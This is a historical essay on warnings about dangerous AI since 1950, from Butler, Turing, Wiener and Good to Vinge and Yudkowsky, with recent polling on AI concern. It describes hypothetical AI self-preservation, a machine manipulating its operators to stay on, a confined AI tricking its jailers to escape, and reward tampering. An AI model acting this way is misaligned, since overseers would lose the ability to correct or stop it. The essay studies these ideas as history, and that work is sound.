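# Forecasts of dangerous AI since 1950 and the sudden rise in concern

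## What counts as a forecast of dangerous AI, and how is concern measured?

Forecasts of dangerous AI are predictions that machines able to match or outdo people at intellectual work could do serious harm. The harms range from lost jobs to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The gravest forecasts concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Mathematicians and computer scientists began publishing such warnings around 1950, when few electronic computers existed.

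Concern here means the belief that AI may do serious harm, as shown in surveys, statements or action. A common account is that nearly everyone ignored the warnings for decades, and then concern rose in sudden jumps. Researchers became more worried around 2014 and again in 2023, and the public in 2023 and again in September 2026, amid warnings about rogue AI agents. This account could be wrong. Researchers may have weighed the warnings and rejected them for decent reasons, rather than ignored them. Or concern may have grown steadily, and look sudden only because pollsters began to ask about it late.

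If the jumps in concern are real, they have two main possible explanations, and both could be true. People may have reacted to gains in capability, meaning what AI systems can do as measured by tests or by results in the world. Concern may also have spread by cascade, a process in which each person's public stance makes others more likely to take the same stance, so that opinion can shift a long way on little new evidence.

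### The course of AI since 1956

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Early programs proved theorems in logic and played passable draughts, but further progress came more slowly than their creators expected. Funding for AI and belief in its progress fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods researchers call AI winters. The present era began in 2012, when a program built with deep learning (the training of many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data) won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. AI became widely known to the public after November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write prose on almost any subject. In 2025 and 2026, companies turned the models behind such chatbots into capable agents, which carry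 out long tasks on a computer, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

### The parts of a warning

An invented warning might say that by 2040 someone will build a machine more capable than its makers, that it will seize the computers it needs for its own ends, that the chance of this is one in five, and that governments should therefore license such work now. This warning contains five claims, about whether a capable machine will exist, when it will exist, how it would do harm, how likely the harm is, and what people should do about it. Any of these claims can be right even if the others are wrong.

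The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI but did not warn of its dangers, was more accurate about the next few decades than about what machines could eventually do. In a combative 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he likened AI research to alchemy and correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade. He also held that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which chatbots now handle routinely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, included the point about language among his "astoundingly prescient" predictions, which was fair when they wrote. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop made the opposite mistake. They correctly thought machines could learn to use language and form abstractions, but they hoped ten men could make a significant advance in two months.

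Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types. Timelines put a date on a milestone. Scenarios state what would follow if some condition held, for example that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment. Plans state that a given method would achieve a given goal. The fourth type covers general claims about the field, such as that AI systems of most designs will show certain dangerous behaviours. Most claims about harm are conditional, like scenarios, because they apply only once the machine exists. A recommendation counts as a prediction only if someone adds the claim that it would work.

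Forecasts also differ in the kind of machine they predict. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Armstrong and colleagues use "AI" alone for something close to that, a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance". Other forecasts were narrower. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass his test of conversation 30% of the time. A machine could pass such a test and still be unable to run a laboratory or a company, so his date is not a date for human-level AI. Some warnings concern a further stage, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve themselves ever faster.

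The probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI by a given year is the chance that such AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it does catastrophic harm if it exists. Two people can therefore agree on a total of 10% for different reasons. One may think the AI has a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, while the other is sure it will arrive and puts the danger at 10%. News of rapid technical progress should alarm the first person far more, because the second already expects the AI to arrive. Many warnings contain no number, only a "could" or a "will", and the difference matters. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues judged his argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

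### What can and cannot be scored

Only a dated warning, one that names a year or a period, can be proved wrong about timing. Undated predictions are more common. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, searched the online literature for AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, Armstrong and colleagues report, of which 95 gave a timeline for the development of AI. The other 162, over three-fifths, cannot be judged right or wrong on when AI would arrive.

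A flat prediction can be marked right or wrong if it includes a date. Grading a forecaster's confidence also requires a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so researchers average scores over many questions. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) applies the mean Brier score to forecasts from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. One of the questions was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April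 2013.

The Brier score is popular partly because it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but announces q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on what she announces, and it is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by announcing what she believes. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* notes that this incentive may disappear when forecasters compete for rank.

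All of this works only for well-defined questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes tournament questions as specific, time-bound and verifiable, and objects that real situations are messier. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI. It is easy to settle whether a program will reach a certain mark on a certain test by December, but two honest judges could look at the same events and disagree about whether people have lost control of AI.

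Extinction is a stranger case. Imagine that one forecaster gives a 30% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, they score 0.09 and 0.0001, and the second looks far wiser. If humanity does not survive, the first forecaster's 0.49 beats the second's 0.98, but nobody is left to write it down. The only scores that can ever enter the record favour the lower number, whatever the true risk was, and a forecaster who cared about nothing but her record should say zero. (Survivors of a collapse short of extinction could in principle mark a forecast correct, if anyone still kept the tally.)

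Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts about existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Still, a 2022 tournament brought together experts on existential risk and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, says that this record covered short time horizons. Skill at forecasting events a few months away may or may not carry over to forecasts that extend to the end of the century.

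The most common argument against these warnings, that people have made them since 1950 and nothing has happened, refutes a warning of catastrophe by 2000 but is weak against an undated one. Suppose someone initially gives equal odds to a warning that human-level AI, once built, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and to the only alternative, that it poses no danger. Until such a machine exists, no catastrophe is expected on either view, so quiet years should not change those odds. Even if the machine is built and the whole period of danger passes without a catastrophe, the probability that the warning was sound falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the warning had put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, the probability that it was sound would fall to about 9%.

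Sceptics can fairly reply that an undated warning deserves little credit for surviving years without a disaster, since those years could not count against it. Support has to come from other evidence, such as AI systems misbehaving on a small scale in the way its author described.

### Measures of concern

Concern is no easier to measure than accuracy. There are five usual measures, and each has a blind spot.

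| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | The probabilities and dates that people in the field will give in private | The views of those who do not reply; most of the period before the 2010s, when such surveys were rare |
| Public polls | The share of people who agree with a worry when a pollster describes it | How much they care, and whether the worry had crossed their minds before |
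| Counts of news articles | How much attention editors give the subject | Whether readers believe what they read, and whether the articles are alarmed or mocking |
| Public statements and open letters | Who will put their name to a worry, and on what date | Silent agreement; signatures that people gave because others had signed |
| Money and staff | What people will give up to reduce the danger | Concern among people with no money to give; a single rich donor can move the total |

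The most important distinction in measuring public concern is between agreement, which is what people say when asked about an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue occupies them unprompted. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That result measures agreement and doesn't show how much the issue occupies people unprompted.

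Every month, the polling company Gallup asks Americans "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers (Gallup, 2026). In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living, according to Gallup's running table of replies, *Most Important Problem*. The technology figure had not exceeded 1% in any month that year.

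The 1% is a rough number. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so someone who fears that AI will take her job may appear under unemployment. Interviewing for the September poll began on the first of the month, which may have been too early to catch much of that month's alarm. In a sample of 1,200 adults, the size Gallup used in July, 1% is twelve people. Later polls do not suggest that AI rose to the top of the list, though. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that inflation was still Americans' most important issue in early October, with the share choosing it at a new high. At the end of that month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI could still have risen from near the bottom of the list to the middle.

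Polls also mix different worries about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October, 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, while 84% saw it as a threat to American workers (summarised by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). When Quinnipiac University made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), but they could have any of these dangers in mind. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who fear technology will make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27%. That is a real rise in concern about technology,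 but it doesn't measure concern about loss of control.

Even the direction of change can depend on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, based on a poll of 18–21 September. That same month, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. People may well have become more afraid of AI's effects on the world without changing their minds about its effects on their own daily lives.

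## What did the first warnings say?

### Samuel Butler's evolving machines

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he had got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony.

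Butler argued that machines descend from simpler machines much as animals descend from simpler animals, but change far faster, with usefulness to people playing the part of natural selection. He thought each improvement gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect has done for us, so that in the course of ages we would become the inferior race. He expected the machines to keep us kindly, as we keep horses and dogs, rather than attack us, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. People would lose their supremacy by coming to depend on machines, as more of them spent their lives tending them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that any objection that this was impossible only proved that our servitude had begun.

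The letter is at least partly a joke, but it describes a real mechanism: people advance the machines out of self-interest, so the machines don't need to want anything. The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because if people keep the machines that serve them best, machines should get better at serving them, just as breeding made dogs tamer than wolves. Butler needed some point at which the machines could do without us. He hinted that it would come when they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was very remote.

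Samuel Butler was writing about watches and the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. He gave no year for when machines would come to rule the world, calling it "simply a question of time". He gave no probability either, because he claimed that no truly philosophic person could doubt it would happen. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed their newer machines after reading a treatise on the danger. The treatise also includes the argument that machines may have little consciousness now but could develop more, as animals did.

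### Turing and the power switch

Newspapers were printing such warnings by the late 1940s. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported in September 1948, in a headline reproduced in Afflictor's *Old Print Article*, that the scientist Warren McCulloch "Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World". Other papers wrote of "the controlled monster" becoming "the monster in control", according to *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press essay.

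Turing discussed the subject in two talks in 1951. In one, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he supposed that machines could think and learn from experience. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, an idea he credited to *Erewhon*. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes this passage.

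The other talk, a BBC broadcast called "Can Digital Computers Think?", contains his remark about the switch. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. His point was that people would lose their standing as the cleverest things on Earth even if the switch worked, and he did not argue that it would fail.

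Turing seems to have been joking about something he believed. According to the Oxford University Press essay, he was mocking the alarmists, since he cited a satire, compared the danger to being superseded by the pig or the rat, and called the prospect "remote". The pig is certainly a joke, but Turing went on to say that the new danger was much closer than the one from pigs, that it was "not astronomically remote", and that it could well make us anxious. He gave no probability that the danger would come, but he thought that if it did, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2951.

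The best machine available to Turing was the Ferranti Mark 1 at Manchester. Late in 1951 his colleague Dietrich Prinz got it to solve chess problems in which White mates in two moves, but it could not play a whole game. Turing assumed that the more intelligent party ends up in charge, but he did not explain how.

### Wiener's fast machine with the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and had warned for a decade about automation's effect on jobs. On 27 December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of learning machines at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. The journal Science published an adapted version in May 1960.

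In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) based his argument on a program that played draughts. A simple program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, although it was clumsy in the endgame. Wiener wrote that machines played chess like a fair amateur.

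From this he drew a modest conclusion, that the makers of such machines no longer had complete control of them. The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To stop a machine in time, people need a way to stop it and the knowledge that they should.
2. A machine that works much faster than people can follow deprives them of that knowledge. They may be able to understand what it did, but perhaps only long after it has finished.
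3. If its actions are also irrevocable, nobody can correct it afterwards.
4. Everything then depends on the purpose people gave it at the start.
5. People often state a purpose badly, and the machine will pursue what they stated.

Norbert Wiener wrote that we had better be sure we have given a machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He compared an off switch to the muscles of a patient with locomotor ataxia. The muscles may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is useless to someone who cannot tell what the machine is doing.

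Wiener's best example was nuclear war. He expected that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival. A launch would be fast and irrevocable, and nobody could test the machine's policy beforehand.

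His bottle factory is a poorer illustration. The owner sets it to produce as many bottles as possible, learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt. The purpose was wrong, but six months gave him plenty of time to notice the unsold bottles. The argument is strong only where people cannot test a machine slowly or undo what it has done.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He observed that we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that a clever Greek slave must often have managed his Roman master. This is a separate and weaker argument, because a slave has interests of his own that his master overrides, and nothing suggested that the draughts program had interests.

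Wiener gave neither a date nor a probability for disaster. The only dated forecast he mentioned came from some of his friends, who expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. He declined to endorse it, but it proved accurate when the chess machine Belle reached master strength in 1983. He also didn't think machines were close to general superiority over people. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964) whether machines might learn more than man, he replied "certainly not for a long time, if ever".

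Newspapers often covered Wiener, who wrote in a 1956 autobiography that he had decided on "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). About three years after his book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, Time's *Come the Revolution* called him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. An article in Time reported that many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* says that reporters presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and it reproduces press clippings, including one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". The word "Evil" leaves out the new part of his argument, that the machine does harm by doing exactly what people told it to do. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes light verse from 1961 by Felicia Lamport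 in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the draughts program, and he disliked the use Wiener had made of it. His reply, which had "A Refutation" in its title, appeared in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. The machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has laid down. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

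Samuel was right that his program had no will, which defeats the comparison with slaves. He also had the stronger case on the present danger, since the learning machines of 1960 played board games. But Wiener's main argument does not need a machine with a will. The bottle factory has no aim beyond its owner's, and it ruins him because he stated that aim badly. Wiener mentioned genies because they take wishes literally, but Samuel replied as if the point were their magic.

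The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in is true in the sense that Samuel's program and the record of its games together determined every move it made. But that does not mean Samuel could foresee the moves. He had put in a method for finding good weights, the method found weights he had not chosen, and the program then beat him. Wiener had attacked this claim at the start of his article, and in the passages quoted Samuel repeats it without answering the objection.

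He probably conceded more than he meant to with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. If a machine can derive new aims from the ones its programmer wrote down, people need to know what the new aims will be. Omohundro's "drives" of 2008 are subsidiary intentions of this sort. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) explains that a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, even if nobody programs that reason in.

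Samuel continued to dismiss the danger, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he reviewed an older paper of Wiener's and wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel much preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the machine was dangerous only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Yet Wiener's 1960 argument was similar, except that it also considered the machine's speed.

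Samuel had a stronger case about factories. In August 1950 Wiener estimated that the tools of the automatic factory would take roughly 10 or 20 years to become established, according to a newspaper report that Afflictor reprints. Such factories were still not fully in place in 1981. In a draft of his comments, Samuel (1981) explained that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world and how much even menial factory work depends on sight. He also admitted there that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. Samuel thought Wiener would have been even more frightened if he had foreseen this.

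### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's machine could be stupid and still do great harm. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was concerned with machines cleverer than anyone. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that, above some critical level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good applied this to intelligence in 1959, as *AI Risk & Opportunity* shows, and gave the argument its best-known form in a 1965 paper. Burden and colleagues quote the central passage, which amounts to this:

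1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

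The explosion does not follow from the premises alone. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 50% better than itself. After ten generations the machines are about 58 times as good as the first. Now suppose that improvements get harder to find, so that the gain is 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and keeps halving. Each machine still designs a better one, but the total never exceeds about 2.4 times the starting point. Good needed the gains to hold up, and to come quickly, and no definition can guarantee either. His definition also compares the machine with any one person, while whole industries design computers. (Many copies of the machine working together might make up the difference.)

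The danger in the argument is that the machine might not be docile. The proviso about docility is also nearly circular, because a docile machine would tell us how to control it, but the machine we would most need to control is one that is not docile. Good had seen the difficulty in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

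Turing had imagined people deciding when to cut a machine's power, and in 1970 Good pointed out that a clever machine might influence who those people were. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes, he suggested that the machine could recommend its own operators and advise that they be well paid and old enough not to worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good didn't explain why the machine would try to stay on, but a subsidiary intention of the kind Samuel had described would give it a reason.

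In 1965 the best programs could solve first-year calculus problems, prove geometry theorems and help design electric motors, but none could design a computer. Good thought the machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, but he gave no date or odds for the harm. In 1970 he argued that the matter deserved attention even if the chance of an early arrival was small. He proposed an association to study it and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

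### Weizenbaum and the judgements machines should not make

Good feared a machine that would take control from people, but other writers feared that people would hand it over. In his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, a few weeks before he died, Wiener called robots taking over the earth "science fiction", unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". He said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade added competition between states. A government would get poor advice if it withheld information from its machine, but if it withheld nothing, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that Cade expected governments to surrender anyway, to avoid being dominated by rivals that already had.

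Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, turned the worry about handing decisions to machines into a moral argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The argument grew out of his experience with ELIZA, a program he described in 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy about her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. Although ELIZA understood nothing, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy.

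Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement. He argued that a judge or a therapist draws on having lived a human life, with a body, a childhood and the prospect of death, and a computer has none of these. However well it calculates, it will be alien to the people whose cases it decides. He concluded that some tasks should not be given to computers even if computers could perform them. He also feared large programs that many people had patched over many years and that nobody understood any longer. Institutions would keep relying on them, and no one could say who was responsible for the results.

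The obvious objection is that patients might prefer a program that cured them to a human therapist who did not, or to no therapist. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, published a hostile review titled "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum's moral claim is hard to test because it does not depend on how well the machine performs, but his observation about people is easier to check. His evidence for it was a program far simpler than the best programs of 1976, which could discuss a toy world of blocks in English or recommend antibiotics for blood infections. He gave no probability or date for the harm, which he thought had already begun.

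## Why did most researchers set the warnings aside?

Researchers knew about these warnings, and in 1972 many of them took the danger seriously. That year, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a poll that included a question on whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

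Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh and published the poll, also organised a meeting on the subject at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. He and nine other men from universities and industry attended. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Michie had chosen papers by Good and Weizenbaum as background, and the group's list of dangers included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", cut-throat international competition, and new tools for political megalomaniacs. The participants then signed a conclusion that the technology needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. Michie tried and failed to hold a second meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

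So these researchers had noticed the danger but put off dealing with it. Over the next decade, their field largely stopped discussing the kind of machine that would pose it.

### An embarrassing subject

The field's founders had made bold forecasts, and some had failed publicly. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program Simon wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

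In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI money, so its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, which opens Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), harshly criticized attempts to build general-purpose robots. He found that programs worked only where programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

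Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by trying sequences of actions, with ten possible actions at each step. There are a thousand sequences of three steps and a million of six, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Programs that did well on a table-top of toy blocks would therefore fail in a larger world, even on better hardware. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

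Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was, and one calls 1975 to 1985 a boom. Luke Muehlhauser read several of their books for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found they agreed that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of promising it (Muehlhauser 2016). After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility.

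In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He said researchers were privately proud of their weird ideas but very defensive when critics said they had crossed the border. This defensiveness hurt warnings as much as promises. Anyone who warned of a machine more capable than its makers was also claiming that somebody might build one, and that claim had just embarrassed the whole field.

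Money returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's knowledge to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about useful products, and older researchers distrusted even that excitement. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel where McDermott described an "AI Winter" in which every company lost interest and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Roger Schank of Yale admitted he had once given himself ten years to solve certain problems, and the ten years were up. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, urged the researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", but he mainly meant lost jobs and invaded privacy. Schank, who spoke next, said he didn't think it mattered what the general public believed.

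Muehlhauser's figures suggest that discussion of the subject faded. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and he knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005. People working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the collection and might have missed forecasts from other circles, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. News coverage of AI also declined, reaching a low in 1995.

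### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Dreyfus's objection went deeper than missed deadlines. He argued that nobody could write human skill down as rules, because the person writing them would have to decide in advance which facts matter.

His best example is a bet on a horse race. A gambler looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that examines every possibly relevant fact never finishes, while one that examines a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. The programmer could add a second program to pick out the relevant facts, but that program would need its own way of telling what was relevant, and so on without end.

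Language has the same difficulty, because the meaning of each word depends on the others. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gives an example from the researcher Terry Winograd. City councilmen refused some women a permit to demonstrate, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated revolution. Readers use their wide knowledge of politics to see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second.

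Dreyfus thought that people cope by keeping countless facts at the edge of attention, seeing what is essential, and leaving an ambiguity alone until they need to resolve it. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle, but he thought this hopeless in practice. He expected digital computers to do well at simple formal tasks, have little success at chess, and fail at everyday language and riddles. He wrote that the field must await "computers of an entirely different sort" for those last two. If he was right, the work then under way would not produce a dangerous machine.

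Researchers seem to have learned their caution mostly from their own programs, rather than being talked out of worrying by Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT subtitled his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies", and Muehlhauser found that the field hardly answered Dreyfus's critique and often misrepresented it.

### Too early, and no will of its own

John McCarthy told the Serbelloni meeting that it was "too early to speculate" about the effects of AI. Lighthill considered anything after 2000 too uncertain to mention. In the 1972 poll, 42% of respondents put human-level AI more than fifty years away. McCarthy also hoped AI would help with the problem by letting people foresee the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972.

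Powell argues that the "too early" argument was disingenuous, since the men who made it freely forecast the future and some feared for their grants. Her best evidence is that Michie changed his plans. In April 1971 he proposed a meeting entirely about threats, but by the time it took place he knew that Lighthill's verdict endangered his own laboratory, and the agenda also included benefits. Money probably influenced the discussion. But researchers who wanted grants could also sincerely think the danger was remote, since the robots of 1972 had trouble telling everyday objects apart.

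The other reassurance was that machines have no desires. Arthur Samuel had said so in his reply to Wiener, and McCarthy made a more careful version of the argument in 1972. He thought robots were unlikely to start wanting freedom or power, because somebody would have to take the trouble to program human motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have them tell us how to reach our goals within limits we set.

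McCarthy made an exception for machines that improve themselves in ways their makers do not understand. For example, a machine that learns to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy considered existing attempts at such machines too primitive to be dangerous, and he expected AI to come from researchers who first worked out what intelligence is and then programmed it. His confidence therefore depended partly on a guess about how people would build AI.

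### The people who kept warning

From the late 1980s, the warnings came mostly from a few people at the edge of the field or outside it. Some of them met on internet mailing lists devoted to the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to this group of 1990s futurists. The best-known people who gave the warnings disagreed about what the danger was and even about whether to be afraid.

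Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that AI mainly lacked computing power. He predicted that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers had roughly the power of a brain, and that the machines would then outcompete us. Though his forecast was as drastic as anyone's, he did not mean it as a warning. He regarded the machines as humanity's children and was fairly content to let them inherit the world.

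In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the human era would end soon afterwards. He doubted that people would hold back from building it, because anyone who did would lose to a rival. He also doubted that they could keep such a machine confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would eventually come up with advice that seemed helpful to the jailers but also allowed an escape.

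Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience in 2000 with an article in Wired. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves and depended more on knowledge than on the rare materials and huge plants that nuclear weapons require, so small groups might cause enormous harm. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

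Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, at first wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He soon decided that great intelligence would not make a machine kind, and that its designers would have to build the kindness in. By 2008 he was arguing that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms.

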